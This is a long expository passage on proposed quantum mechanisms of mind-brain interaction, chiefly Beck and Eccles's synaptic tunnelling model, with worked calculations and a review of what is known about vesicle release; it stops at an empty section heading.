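# Quantum synaptic release and the quantum Zeno effect as proposed mechanisms of mind-brain interaction

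## The problem the proposals address and the physics they use

Interactionist dualism is the view that a nonphysical mind and the physical brain each cause changes in the other. On this view, a burned hand causes pain, and a decision to raise an arm causes the arm to go up. Descartes, the view's best-known defender, placed the point of contact in the pineal gland. In the late twentieth century, a few scientists used quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the atomic scale, to propose new points of contact. Friedrich Beck, a German physicist, and John Eccles, an Australian neurophysiologist, chose the synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to the next. Henry Stapp, an American physicist, chose attention, which he treated as a kind of measurement the mind makes on the brain.

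### The argument from causal closure

Both proposals respond to an argument against dualism that runs roughly as follows.

1. Every brain event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, or else physical causes fix its probability.
2. A nonphysical mind makes a difference to the brain only if it settles something about a brain event that physical causes leave unsettled.
3. So a nonphysical mind makes no difference to the brain.

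The first premise applies causal closure to the brain. Causal closure is the general thesis that every physical event that has a cause either has a sufficient physical cause or has its probability fixed by physical causes. The clause about probability is there because of quantum mechanics. The philosopher Montero, in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, finds two faults in the simpler idea that every physical event has a physical cause. The big bang may have had no cause, and a physical cause might be only part of what an event needs. Her repaired version holds that whatever has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical one. But nothing seems to be sufficient for the decay of a particular radioactive atom at a particular moment, so this version doesn't cover quantum events, which may be most of the world. Philosophers therefore stretch "sufficient cause" to include a cause that fixes the chances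 of its possible effects. Gabbani (2013) quotes such a wording from the philosopher David Papineau, dated 1990. *Ontological Indeterminism undermines Kim's Exclusion Argument* goes further, arguing that a cause that could have had any of several effects was sufficient for none of them, so the older claim that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause is false.

A dualist could reply that the arm's going up has two sufficient causes, one physical and one mental, as a man may die from two bullets that strike at once. Papineau's version of the argument, set out in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, includes a premise that rules this out. Few interactionists want to make this reply anyway, because it implies that the arm would have gone up even without the decision.

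Closure is less secure than the argument makes it look. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* describes a world physically identical to ours in which one nonphysical agent stops another from interfering with a billiard ball. The first agent makes a difference to where the ball goes, yet no physical law fails. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that the physical facts don't logically entail closure. The better case for closure is inductive. According to Montero, Papineau argues that physiologists spent the twentieth century looking closely inside living bodies and found only familiar physical forces. A specific discovery could overturn such evidence, so a dualist gains something by naming a site in the brain and a mechanism.

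### Why quantum indeterminism looked like an opening

In classical physics, the complete state of the brain and its surroundings at one moment determines everything that happens afterwards, whereas in standard quantum mechanics it determines only the probabilities of different outcomes. According to Mohrhoff, in *The Physics of Interactionism*, the astronomer Arthur Eddington was probably the first to suggest publicly, in 1935, that a mind might act on its brain by influencing those probabilities. The physicist Henry Margenau later proposed that the brain develops by ordinary physical law into a state with several possible outcomes, the mind alters their probabilities, and one outcome then occurs. Margenau thought that no energy need pass from mind to brain, which would answer the old objection that a thing without mass or energy can't push anything. Cucu (2020), in *Does Consciousness-Collapse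 Quantum Mechanics Facilitate Dualistic Mental Causation?*, explains that the idea is also attractive because quantum theory gives only probabilities for what would have happened without the mind's interference, so the mind seems able to make a difference without violating any regularity.

Quantum indeterminacy leaves the mind less room to act than it seems to. Nobody can predict a single quantum event, but statistical laws govern a long run of similar ones, and the probability clause in causal closure covers this case. If the mind doesn't change the probabilities, it is hard to see what it contributes, but Mohrhoff argues that if it does, it changes the statistics and so departs from physical law. Another worry is that randomness doesn't account for purpose, since a random twitch is no closer to a decision than a determined one.

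Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that quantum events occur in the brain. This is beyond reasonable doubt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004), since they occur in all matter; its *Notes to Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* list proton tunnelling among the examples from biology. The second, much stronger claim is that these events affect behaviour, which would require a microscopic outcome to grow until it changed which neurons fire and which muscles move. The third is that a mind influences the events, and this would not follow even if the second were true. Someone who used a Geiger counter to make decisions would act on quantum events, but his mind would not influence the radioactive atoms.

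### One particle, two places

Suppose that a particle sits in a box with an energy barrier down the middle, so that a detector can find it on the left (L) or on the right (R). Quantum theory also allows a state that combines the two:

ψ = a|L⟩ + b|R⟩

The brackets are physicists' notation for a state. A combination of this kind is a superposition, and the numbers a and b are its amplitudes. Amplitudes can be complex numbers, but real numbers are enough here. Under the Born rule, the probability of a measurement outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. With a = 0.866 and b = 0.5, a detector has a 75% chance of finding the particle on the left and a 25% chance of finding it on the right.

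If the detector finds the particle on the right, a second measurement made immediately afterwards will also find it there. On the standard account, the first measurement has therefore changed the state from the superposition to |R⟩ alone. Physicists call this abrupt, random change collapse. Between measurements, the state changes smoothly and deterministically, according to the Schrödinger equation.

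It is tempting to suppose that the particle was on one side all along and that the odds only express ignorance. The density matrix, a table of numbers that gives the outcome probabilities of a quantum system even when its exact state is unknown, makes the difference visible. For this particle the table has two rows and two columns. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of left and right, and the off-diagonal entries are the product of the two amplitudes, 0.866 × 0.5 = 0.433. Here it is for the superposition, and again after the off-diagonal terms have vanished:

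| | L (before) | R (before) | L (after) | R (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.75 | 0 |
| **R** | 0.433 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A detector that measures only the particle's position can't tell the two cases apart, since the odds are 75 to 25 in both. An experimenter can distinguish them by testing whether the particle is in the equal superposition of left and right, which in a symmetrical box is its state of lowest energy. The probability of "yes" is half the sum of all four matrix entries, which is 0.93 before and 0.5 after. The difference comes from the off-diagonal terms, and physicists call it interference between alternatives.

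Decoherence is the loss of that interference when a system becomes correlated with its surroundings. An air molecule bounces off the particle differently depending on whether the particle is on the left or the right, so it carries away a trace of the particle's position. In the description of the particle alone, each collision multiplies the off-diagonal terms by a factor that measures how similar the molecule's two possible states are. The factor is 1 if the collision leaves no trace and 0 if it leaves a perfectly clear one. Even if each collision leaves only a faint trace, with a factor of 0.9, fifty collisions reduce the off-diagonal terms from 0.433 to about 0.002. The states that a given environment leaves distinguishable and stable form its pointer basis. Here they are left and right, because collisions register position. Warm, wet tissue contains many particles that can collide with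 a system, and how long a superposition could last there matters to both proposals.

Decoherence doesn't produce a single outcome. The second table still contains both 0.75 and 0.25, and the superposition persists, now spread into the surroundings. Explaining why an observer sees only one result requires something further, either a real collapse or an interpretation of the theory without collapse.

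In tunnelling, a particle starts entirely on the left of a barrier, with too little energy to climb it. A marble would stay there forever. The particle's quantum state shrinks inside the barrier but doesn't fall to zero by the far side, so an amplitude for being on the right builds up, and a detector will sometimes find the particle there. The chance falls exponentially as the barrier gets wider, and steeply as the particle gets heavier. Electrons readily tunnel across gaps that almost completely stop a whole molecule.

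### The synapse, and the word "quantal"

At a chemical synapse, a narrow gap separates two nerve cells. The sending cell's terminal contains vesicles, small membrane bags filled with a transmitter chemical. When a nerve impulse arrives, the change in voltage opens channels in the terminal's membrane and calcium ions flow in. The calcium binds to proteins that make a vesicle fuse with the membrane and empty its transmitter into the gap, a step called transmitter release, or exocytosis. The transmitter drifts across and attaches to receptors on the receiving cell, opening ion channels that make that cell more or less likely to fire. Often an impulse releases no transmitter. The chance that one impulse causes release at a given site is the release probability, which Mohrhoff puts at about a quarter to a third for the terminals Eccles had in mind.

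Physiologists call this release "quantal", a word that has misled people. It dates from the early 1950s, when Bernard Katz and his colleagues recorded from frog muscle and found that its electrical responses to the nerve came in multiples of a small unit. Each unit turned out to be the response to the contents of one vesicle. "Quantal" means that release occurs in packets of roughly fixed size. Each packet contains thousands of molecules, and release in packets does not in itself require quantum mechanics.

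Neither the randomness of release nor its occurrence in packets proves that quantum mechanics is involved. Thermal motion and small differences in how much calcium enters could also make an impulse trigger release one time in four. Beck and Eccles assumed that this probability has a quantum origin and then built a model to support the assumption.

### Von Neumann's movable boundary

Stapp's proposal goes back further, to the question of what counts as a measurement. In a 1932 treatise, the mathematician John von Neumann gave quantum theory two laws of change, the smooth Schrödinger evolution and the abrupt change at measurement, and asked where one gives way to the other. The box experiment involves a particle, a detector and an observer. Applying the abrupt change directly to the particle gives the second of the two tables above. If the detector is treated as a quantum system too, its pointer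 becomes correlated with the particle, much as the air molecule did, and the abrupt change comes only when the observer reads the pointer. The table for the particle is the same either way. Von Neumann proved this in general and concluded that the boundary between observed and observer is largely a matter of choice. There must be a boundary, but it can be placed beyond the detector, beyond the eye, or even within the brain.

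Later writers often credited von Neumann with the view that consciousness causes collapse. Laudisa (2025), in *Between Myth and History*, argues that the text doesn't support this. Von Neumann admitted that he had not explained how the abrupt change comes about, and his remarks on subjective perception take up about four of his book's 445 pages. Besides, if the boundary is conventional, it is hard to see how a real physical event could take place there. This is persuasive as history. But the freedom to move the boundary is limited, because experiments could in principle distinguish between different locations for a real collapse, as Chalmers and McQueen (2021) point out in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*. Von Neumann's proof covers only measurements on the particle alone, and a delicate enough measurement on the particle and detector together could reveal whether their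 joint superposition had survived. The claim that collapse really happens in the brain, and no earlier, is therefore a claim about the world that could be wrong.

Fritz London and Edmond Bauer invoked consciousness more openly. In a 1939 booklet, they analysed measurement as an interaction of object, apparatus and observer, and wrote of the "essential role played by the consciousness of the observer". Scholars dispute what they meant. *Quantum Mechanics and Perspectivalism* (2018) reads them as claiming that consciousness helps bring about a definite result, and objects that they introduced it only to rescue the theory. The philosopher Steven French interprets them in light of London's background in phenomenology, the philosophical study of first-person experience. He concludes that they made consciousness central to measurement, but not as a force that triggers collapse. *French on London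 and Bauer, and QBism* (2025) finds his case convincing.

In a 1961 article, the physicist Eugene Wigner explicitly gave consciousness a physical role. He imagined a friend who watches the detector and tells him the result later. If the friend is just another quantum system, then until Wigner asks, the friend is in a superposition of having seen one result and having seen the other. Wigner found this absurd, since the friend would insist on having seen a definite result all along. He concluded that a conscious observer changes the physical state of the thing observed, and that the Schrödinger equation would have to be changed to account for this. He later gave up this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

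Chalmers and McQueen note that physicists tend to reject the idea that consciousness causes collapse because it leads to dualism, while philosophers reject dualism because physics has no gap for a mind to fill. Collapse looks like such a gap, so neither objection counts against the two views held together. That is fair, but the Born rule still fixes the probability of each outcome. If Wigner was right, consciousness made the particle take a side, but the odds stayed at 75 to 25 whatever anyone wanted. Cucu observes that theories of this type set out to explain experiences, not actions. To raise an arm, a mind needs some additional way to influence the brain.

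Beck and Eccles proposed that a tunnelling event inside the nerve terminal triggers transmitter release. On their account, an intention briefly raises the probability of that event at many synapses at once.

Stapp proposed that a person who attends to an intended act poses the same measurement question to the brain repeatedly in quick succession. Sufficiently frequent measurement slows a quantum system's change, which is known as the quantum Zeno effect. Stapp proposed that this effect would hold in place the "template for action", the pattern of brain activity that causes the act if it lasts.

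## Quantum tunnelling as the trigger of transmitter release

Eccles was a dualist long before he had a mechanism to offer. He shared a Nobel Prize in 1963 for work on how nerve cells excite and inhibit one another, and in 1977 he and the philosopher Karl Popper published *The Self and Its Brain*, a defence of interaction between the two. *The Eccles-Beck Approach*, an essay that defends Stapp's rival theory, reports the two reasons he later gave for rejecting materialism. Classical physics doesn't imply that feelings exist at all. And if feelings made no difference to behaviour, evolution would have had no reason to match them to it as closely as it has. (A materialist who thinks that feelings simply are brain processes will reply that they do make a difference.)

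Neither reason explains how a mind could move anything without supplying energy. Eccles found his answer in a 1984 book by Margenau.

### A field that carries no energy

Margenau suggested that the mind is a kind of field. In physics, a field has a value at every point in space, and familiar ones such as the electric field carry energy. Margenau wrote that the "probability field" of quantum mechanics, which gives the chance of finding a particle at each place, carries neither energy nor matter. He thought this was perhaps the mind's closest analogue, although a mind need not have a definite position.

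In *The Effect of Silent Thinking on the Cerebral Cortex*, Eccles quotes these passages at length and applies them to the synapse. Margenau held that if one possible change in the brain needs more energy than another, the body supplies the difference. A vesicle at the membrane seemed to fit this description. Opening the membrane may take a tiny amount of energy, but the escape of the stored transmitter could release some, so Eccles concluded that a mind could alter the chance of release without a net use of energy.

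The analogy between the mind and a quantum probability field is loose. A particle's probability field is the squared magnitude of its amplitude at each point, not a separate thing that steers the particle. Physicists can reshape it only by changing something physical, such as a voltage or the position of a wall. Even if the field carries no energy, it doesn't follow that something outside physics could reshape it without using energy. Eccles claimed only that the mind acts "analogously" to such a field, which leaves open what the mind does.

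### From the vesicle to the grid

He still needed a target light enough for quantum effects to matter. Smith (2008), in *Synapses, Quantum Theory and Panpsychism*, recounts that Eccles at first believed quantum fluctuations could act on the vesicle directly. This was the idea behind his 1986 proposal, and it relied on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, according to which the more narrowly a particle's position is fixed, the less definite its velocity becomes. For an object of mass m whose position is uncertain by Δx, the uncertainty in velocity is roughly

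Δv ≈ ħ/(m Δx)

Here ħ is Planck's constant h, the very small number that sets the scale of quantum effects, divided by 2π.

A vesicle 40 nanometres (nm) across has a mass of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ grams. If its position is uncertain by 1 nm, the uncertainty principle gives a velocity of 3.5 micrometres per second, which would carry it a third of a nanometre in a tenth of a millisecond, too little to open anything. Eccles replied that the vesicle is already in place and only a patch of membrane has to move, perhaps 10 nm in each dimension, with a mass of about 10⁻¹⁸ grams. The same calculation for the patch gives a movement of 10 nm in the same time, which is about what he expected for the opening through which the transmitter escapes.

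The calculation is correct but omits thermal motion. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this gives a free object of that mass a typical speed of 2 metres per second along any given line. The quantum uncertainty in its speed is a tenth of a millimetre per second, about 20,000 times smaller. For the whole vesicle the ratio is about 100,000. The membrane is as warm as its surroundings, so the patch is subject to thermal motion even though, as Eccles pointed out, it doesn't have to push through a viscous fluid. According to Smith, Eccles soon realised that thermal agitation would swamp any effect of this kind.

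Eccles kept the same location but looked for a smaller moving part. Electron microscope studies had shown that the vesicles nearest the membrane sit in a hexagonal array between dense protein projections, a structure called the presynaptic vesicular grid. By Eccles's count, a terminal in the brain has one grid, which usually holds 30 to 50 vesicles, each with 5,000 to 10,000 transmitter molecules. Yet a nerve impulse releases at most one vesicle from the grid, and half the time or more it releases none. Eccles inferred that some subtle organisation in the grid must control its vesicles together, and he described the grid as "paracrystalline", or partly crystal-like. The crystal-like structure mattered later because large numbers of atoms in a crystal can act together in ways that physicists describe as the motion of a single light particle.

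### Many synapses, dendrons and psychons

A change in the probability of release at one synapse would make no difference to behaviour. Eccles proposed that an intention shifts the probability at all the active synapses on a cortical pyramidal cell together. Each of these cells receives about 10,000 synapses of the relevant kind. Suppose that impulses arrive at 1,000 of them and the release probability is 25%. On average 250 will release transmitter, and chance alone will typically move that number up or down by about 14. If an intention raises the probability to 30%, the average becomes 300, well outside the usual variation. Influencing many cells in the same way would enlarge the effect, as would the excitation those cells pass to their neighbours. The shifts must be coordinated, because independent random shifts up and down would largely cancel out, but how the mind could coordinate them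 is a separate problem.

On this hypothesis, the mind only changes how likely an arriving impulse is to release transmitter. The mind alone never makes a neuron fire, so it would have no effect in a silent cortex. Eccles therefore predicted that consciousness disappears when background firing stops, and he cited a form of coma that follows injury to the midbrain. But almost every theory of consciousness, including materialist ones, predicts the same, so the coma isn't evidence for his theory over the others.

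In a 1990 paper for the Royal Society, Eccles divided the brain into units called dendrons and the mind into units called psychons. A dendron is a bundle of dendrites, the branches on which nerve cells receive most of their signals, and it connects to the rest of the brain through many synapses. Eccles paired each dendron with a psychon, an elementary unit of experience. On this view, which he developed in his 1994 book *How the Self Controls Its Brain*, consciousness is made up of psychons.

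Smith asks how the will selects the right synapses, given that some serve the voice and others the limbs. If each psychon acts only on its own dendron, that pairing would explain the selection. But Eccles stipulated this answer. Although bundles of dendrites are visible under a microscope, nobody has an independent way to count psychons or to check which one belongs to which bundle. The tunnelling model that followed doesn't depend on psychons.

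### The 1992 model

In *Quantum aspects of brain activity and the role of consciousness*, Beck and Eccles (1992) start from the observation that the probability of transmitter release is much less than 1 and propose a quantum-mechanical model of release, for which Beck supplied the physics. In their model, something tiny must cross a barrier before a vesicle can open.

An arriving nerve impulse puts the grid into a metastable state, which is temporarily stable but not the most stable state available. *The Eccles-Beck Approach* quotes a later account in which Beck says that the impulse lifts "some electronic configuration" to this level. An energy barrier separates the metastable state from the state that leads to release. The model represents the trigger as a quasiparticle, a pattern of motion shared by many particles that behaves in calculations like a single particle with its own mass.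 A wave travelling round a stadium is a rough comparison, since it has a position and a speed although the spectators stay at their seats.

The quasiparticle lacks the energy to climb the barrier, but it can tunnel. While the metastable state lasts, the quantum state of the trigger becomes a superposition:

ψ = a|still behind the barrier⟩ + b|through the barrier⟩

When the metastable state ends, one of the two alternatives becomes actual. If the quasiparticle has tunnelled through, exocytosis follows irreversibly. If it hasn't, the impulse fails and the vesicle stays where it is. By the Born rule, the probability of release is b². The model works only if the metastable state ends, because with unlimited time the quasiparticle would eventually tunnel through and every impulse would cause release.

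The chance of getting through depends on the barrier. For one attempt, the usual approximation is

P ≈ exp[ −(2/ħ) ∫ √(2M(V(q) − E)) dq ]

M is the quasiparticle's mass, E is its energy, and V(q) is the height of the barrier at position q. The integral covers the stretch where the barrier is higher than E. If the barrier has width w and a flat top at an energy U above E, the formula becomes P ≈ exp[−2w√(2MU)/ħ].

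The values in this example are only illustrative. Suppose a particle with the mass of an electron meets a barrier that is 1 nm wide and stands U = 0.1 electronvolts (eV) above the particle's energy. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery.) The probability P that the particle gets through on a single attempt is about 3.9%. The probability of release within n attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, which is 33% for ten attempts. The ten-attempt probability rises to 66% if U is 0.05 eV and falls to 10% if U is 0.2 eV. A proton facing the original barrier would get through about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts.

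The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the model yields release probabilities between 0 and 0.7, in agreement with observation. The formula allows probabilities up to 1, so the limit of 0.7 must come from the range of barriers and durations that Beck and Eccles considered. The agreement is weak evidence for tunnelling, because the mass, the barrier and the number of attempts could all have been adjusted to match almost any measured release probability.

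The uncertainty of transmitter release does not by itself indicate tunnelling, although *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* (2020) infers tunnelling from it. Even *The Eccles-Beck Approach*, which regards quantum effects at the synapse as inescapable, concedes that the low success rate of release can be modelled classically.

### Quantum or thermal?

To avoid the mistake of 1986, Beck and Eccles asked how light the trigger must be for quantum effects to stand out against heat. A particle confined to a small region can't be completely at rest, because the uncertainty principle rules out a perfectly definite momentum. Confinement therefore gives the particle some energy, and lighter particles get more. Quantum behaviour should dominate if this energy is well above the thermal energy, but if it is well below, the particle's motion is mostly thermal.

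A particle of mass M and momentum p has energy p²/2M. Thermal energy at 310 kelvin is about k_BT = 0.027 eV, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. One estimate of the momentum of a particle confined within a length Δq is h/Δq, the momentum of a particle whose wavelength equals Δq. Another is ħ/(2Δq), the smallest spread in momentum that the uncertainty principle allows if Δq is the spread in position. The first estimate is 4π times the second, and because energy depends on the square of momentum, it gives an energy 16π², or about 158, times as large.

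The results below are for a length of 3 nm, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). For comparison, thermal energy is 27 meV.

| Particle | Energy with h/Δq (meV) | Energy with ħ/(2Δq) (meV) |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | 167 | 1.1 |
| Proton | 0.091 | 0.00058 |
| Calcium ion | 0.0023 | 0.000014 |

With h/Δq, an electron passes the test by a factor of about six, while a proton fails by a factor of about 300 and a calcium ion by more than 10,000. With ħ/(2Δq), everything in the table fails, including the electron. The largest mass that passes falls by the same factor of 158, from 6.3 electron masses to 0.04. The stricter choice rules out an actual electron at this distance, but it doesn't make the model impossible, because a quasiparticle's effective mass can be lower than an electron's.

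The mass limits that other writers attribute to Beck and Eccles clearly suggest that they used h/Δq rather than ħ/(2Δq). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they put the boundary between quantum and thermal processes at about 0.01 eV and concluded that a particle confined within several nanometres must have an effective mass below 10 electron masses. For a threshold of exactly 0.01 eV and a length of 4 nm, h/Δq gives a limit of 9.4 electron masses, while ħ/(2Δq) gives 0.06.

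*Understanding Physical Processes in Describing a State of Consciousness* (2023) gives a limit of six hydrogen masses, or about 11,000 electron masses, which is very different from the earlier figure for the same model. The two figures are compatible because the limit depends on the square of the length. If Δq is 0.1 nm, about the width of an atom, and the thermal energy is ½k_BT, the average for motion along one line, then h/Δq gives 6.1 hydrogen masses. The other choice of momentum gives only 71 electron masses. On the atomic scale, a proton would fall below the limit of six hydrogen masses, but a calcium ion, with the mass of 40 hydrogen atoms, would not.

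Neither momentum is exactly right for a particle in a box. In its lowest state, a particle between two hard walls has momentum h/(2Δq), where Δq is the distance between the walls. Its energy is then a quarter of the value in the table's first column. For an electron in a 3 nm box, this is 42 meV, or one and a half times the thermal energy, so an electron narrowly passes the test.

Passing this test also doesn't show that the particle would tunnel through a barrier more often than heat would lift it over. The chance that heat supplies an energy U is roughly exp(−U/k_BT), which for the 0.1 eV barrier is 2.4% per attempt. An electron tunnels through 1 nm of that barrier on 3.9% of attempts, so the two rates are similar. If the barrier is 3 nm wide, tunnelling falls to 0.006%, and thermal crossings are about 400 times more frequent. The model therefore needs a particle of low mass and a barrier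 that is either thin or high enough to keep thermal crossings rare. A high barrier also makes tunnelling rarer, so the trigger would need more attempts to reach a realistic release probability. Cooling would help to distinguish the two routes, because it sharply reduces thermal crossings but hardly affects tunnelling through a fixed barrier.

The threshold energy of 0.01 eV corresponds to a timescale of about 4 × 10⁻¹³ seconds, found by dividing Planck's constant by the energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 10⁻¹² seconds as the upper limit for processes in the quantum regime. Cellular processes take 10⁻⁹ seconds or longer, so Beck and Eccles could treat tunnelling separately from them, with the barrier fixed.

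### An electron as the trigger

A quasiparticle of unspecified composition is hard to look for, and later versions of the model made the trigger more definite. Beck and Eccles (1998), in *Quantum Processes in the Brain*, describe it as an electron transfer in the synaptic membrane. An electron fits the mass limit, and electron transfer is common in living things. In respiration and photosynthesis, electrons tunnel from one molecule to another.

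The chemist Rudolph Marcus began publishing the theory of electron transfer between molecules in 1956. An electron sits on one molecule, the donor, and can move to another, the acceptor. The surrounding atoms have settled into positions that lower its energy there. The electron can tunnel only when random motion briefly brings these atoms into an arrangement in which it would have the same energy on either molecule, because otherwise the jump would not conserve energy. If it does tunnel, the atoms settle around its new position and it rarely returns.

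For weakly connected molecules, chemists usually write the rate as

k = (2π/ħ) H² (4πλk_BT)^(−1/2) exp[ −(λ + ΔG)²/(4λk_BT) ]

H is the strength of the connection between donor and acceptor, and it falls exponentially with distance, as expected for tunnelling. ΔG is the energy difference between the final and initial states. λ is the reorganisation energy, which is the energy needed to move the atoms into the positions that suit the electron's new location while the electron stays where it was. In 1976 the physical chemist Joshua Jortner extended the theory by treating molecular vibrations as quantum processes too. This explains why some electron transfers in biology continue at temperatures too low for thermal motion to bring the atoms into a suitable arrangement.

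The identification makes the model more chemically plausible, but it also makes the result depend heavily on heat. If λ is 0.8 eV, a reasonable value for a protein, and ΔG is zero, the exponential factor at body temperature is about 1 in 1,800. This factor describes how rarely thermal motion puts the surrounding atoms into the right arrangement for the electron to tunnel. Thermal motion therefore largely determines when tunnelling can occur, and the uncertainty of release would be partly thermal even though a quantum event triggered the release.

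An experimenter would also want to know which molecule at the synapse donates the electron, which one accepts it, and how its arrival opens the vesicle. Other writers have proposed a different particle, such as a Davydov soliton, a pulse of vibration that travels along a protein. Smith doubts that any candidate would work, because the release machinery is far more complex than Eccles imagined.

### Where intention comes in

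The model so far describes a physical trigger with a certain probability of success. It does not involve a mind, so a materialist could accept all of it. Beck and Eccles then add that intention works by "momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which quotes the phrase, notes that they give no further justification for this assumption.

The assumption is hard to fit into the mathematics. The release probability depends on the mass of the trigger, the shape of the barrier and the time available, all of which are physical. An intention could raise the probability by lowering the barrier slightly. In the illustration above, a reduction from 0.1 to 0.086 eV raises the release probability from 33% to 40%. But the barrier consists of atoms and charges, and the mind would have to rearrange them to lower it. Margenau's field was supposed to make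 that kind of push unnecessary. The change would also be hard to distinguish from thermal noise. It is about half the thermal energy, and if the height of the barrier varied by the full thermal energy in either direction, the release probability would range from 23% to 48% without any intention.

Alternatively, the barrier stays as it is and the mind changes the probability of release directly, so that b² no longer gives it. *The Eccles-Beck Approach* interprets the proposal as a claim that mental effort modifies the probabilities of collapse. If that is right, Beck and Eccles use the Born rule to calculate the release probability in the absence of intention, but suspend the rule when someone intends something. The details of the synapse don't settle whether any lawful version of this is possible, which is a question for physics in general.

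To support Eccles, physiologists would therefore have to find an electron transfer that triggers release, and also show that the transfer succeeds more often when a person intends something and that no physical change in the terminal accounts for the increase.

According to Smith, Beck stressed in a 1996 paper on the quantum details of release that he was dealing with the biophysics, not the philosophical problem. By 2001, four years after Eccles's death, he had gone further, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that science "cannot, by its very nature", answer questions about the mind. He continued to work on the physical side, where it is still not known how random events at single synapses could produce ordered activity across many neurons. He suggested that quantum stochastic resonance, in which noise strengthens a weak signal, might help them do so.

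## What is known about the trigger of vesicle release

Beck and Eccles could leave their trigger unidentified in 1992 because physiologists knew little about how a vesicle fuses with the membrane. Biologists have since found most of the proteins involved. A tunnelling trigger would now have to be one of these proteins or act on one.

### From calcium entry to the fusion pore

A nerve impulse opens calcium channels close to the vesicle. According to Smith, at glutamate synapses in the brain, calcium fills a region about 200 nm across, reaches a concentration of 10 to 25 micromolar and stays there for about 300 microseconds before diffusing away. Smith's figure of tens or hundreds of billions of ions in this region must be a mistake, because a sphere 200 nm across at that concentration holds only about 25 to 63 free calcium ions.

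A count of calcium ions that averages 25 varies by about 5 through chance alone, and release magnifies this variation because several ions must act together. Four or five bind to each molecule of synaptotagmin, the protein that senses calcium, and Smith gives about fifteen of these molecules per vesicle. *Nanodomain coupling explains Ca2+ independence of transmitter release time course* reports measurements at a fast synapse in the brain, where release rose with roughly the third power of the calcium concentration outside the cell when that concentration was low. If calcium at the sensor has a similar effect, 20% more of it would increase release by over 70%. The thermal motion of ions could therefore make release uncertain, although averaging over the 300 microseconds would smooth out some of the variation. The ions are poor candidates for tunnelling because they are far too heavy to pass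 the 1992 model's test against heat.

Synaptotagmin works with the SNARE proteins. One of these, synaptobrevin, sits on the vesicle, and two others, syntaxin-1 and SNAP-25, sit on the terminal's membrane. The three wind into a tight bundle of four helices and pull the two membranes towards each other. *Cryo‐EM and NMR Reveal a Membrane‐Gated Doc2B–Munc13‐1 Complex* adds that the bundle probably acts as a local detergent too, and that two further proteins, Munc18-1 and Munc13-1, organise its assembly.

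In a vesicle that is ready for release, this assembly has already begun. *Dynamic nanoscale architecture of synaptic vesicle fusion in mouse hippocampal neurons* describes a "primed" state in which SNARE complexes bridge the two membranes and interact closely with synaptotagmin and another protein, complexin. According to the review *Fusion Pores as Regulators of Quantal Size and Cellular Physiology*, synaptotagmin keeps the release probability low until calcium arrives. Calcium then makes synaptotagmin bind to the membrane, and fusion starts within a fraction of a millisecond. A fusion pore 1 to 2 nm wide opens, and the transmitter escapes through it. *Uncovering the Mechanisms of Intracellular Membrane Trafficking by Reconstituted Membrane Systems* reviews experiments with purified proteins and artificial membranes. These experiments indicate that one SNARE complex is enough for fusion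 but three are needed to keep the new pore open.

Rizo, Jaczynska and Rosenmund write in *Evaluation of synaptotagmin‐1 action models by all‐atom molecular dynamics simulations* (2025) that the mechanism linking calcium sensing to fusion is unknown. In popular models, synaptotagmin bends the membrane, disturbs its lipids or helps bridge the gap between the vesicle and the cell membrane, but these models don't seem to fit the way it binds to the SNARE complex. A defender of Beck and Eccles could argue that the unknown mechanism involves a quantum trigger. So far, though, the proposed mechanisms involve movements of proteins and lipids, which are far heavier than an electron.

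### Heat and the release probability

Fusion needs energy to bend the membranes, remove water from the heads of the lipid molecules and overcome the repulsion between the two surfaces. Estimates of the barrier are typically 25 to 30 k_BT, or 0.67 to 0.80 eV at body temperature. *Additive effects on the energy barrier for synaptic vesicle fusion* treats fusion like an ordinary chemical reaction, with the rate

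k = A exp(−E_a/RT)

E_a is the activation energy per mole, R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and A is a constant found by experiment. The rate depends exponentially on the energy barrier, so when several influences lower the barrier additively, their effects on the rate multiply. Lowering the barrier by 2.3 k_BT makes fusion ten times faster, and lowering it by twice as much makes it a hundred times faster.

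*Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will* (Georgiev, 2021) gives a release probability of 0.35 ± 0.23 per impulse for cortical synapses. Thermal crossing of an energy barrier can easily produce such probabilities. If calcium lowers the barrier for 300 microseconds, and the vesicle fuses at an average rate of 1,440 per second during that time, the probability of release is 1 − exp(−1,440 × 0.0003), or 35%. A barrier half a k_BT higher or lower gives 23% or 51%, respectively. Both the rate in this calculation and the barrier in the tunnelling model can be adjusted to fit the measured probability, so that measurement can't show which mechanism is correct.

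### Smith's objection to the crystal-like grid

In 2008, Smith argued that research on exocytosis had superseded Eccles's grid model. Eccles had imagined a crystal-like array of vesicles that an impulse puts into a metastable state as a whole, whereas biologists had found that each vesicle has its own sensors and fusion proteins. Smith concluded that it was hard to see where quantum fluctuations could significantly affect this biochemistry and so change the probability of release.

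A complex release mechanism could still have a quantum trigger, since electrons tunnel through the enzymes of respiration, which are also complex. The details Smith gives are a stronger objection than his general conclusion. Release depends on several calcium ions, many sensor molecules and large protein helices, and nobody has identified a single low-mass particle among them that determines whether release occurs. Most of the detailed evidence comes from unusually large synapses, such as the calyx of Held in the auditory brainstem, because typical brain synapses are too small for many of the measurements. Anyone who defends a quantum trigger on these grounds would have to explain why small synapses use a different trigger from large ones.

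The grid has also lost part of its original motivation. Eccles inferred that something must coordinate the vesicles because an impulse never released more than one of them. Georgiev cites evidence that a cortical synapse has only one working release site at a time, which would explain the limit without coordination across the grid. He also notes that synapses in the sensory and motor pathways release several vesicles at once and never fail to release transmitter under normal conditions. This reliability doesn't require a different trigger, because if ten independent sites each have a 35% probability of release, at least one will release transmitter 98.7% of the time.

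### Solitons in the SNARE helices

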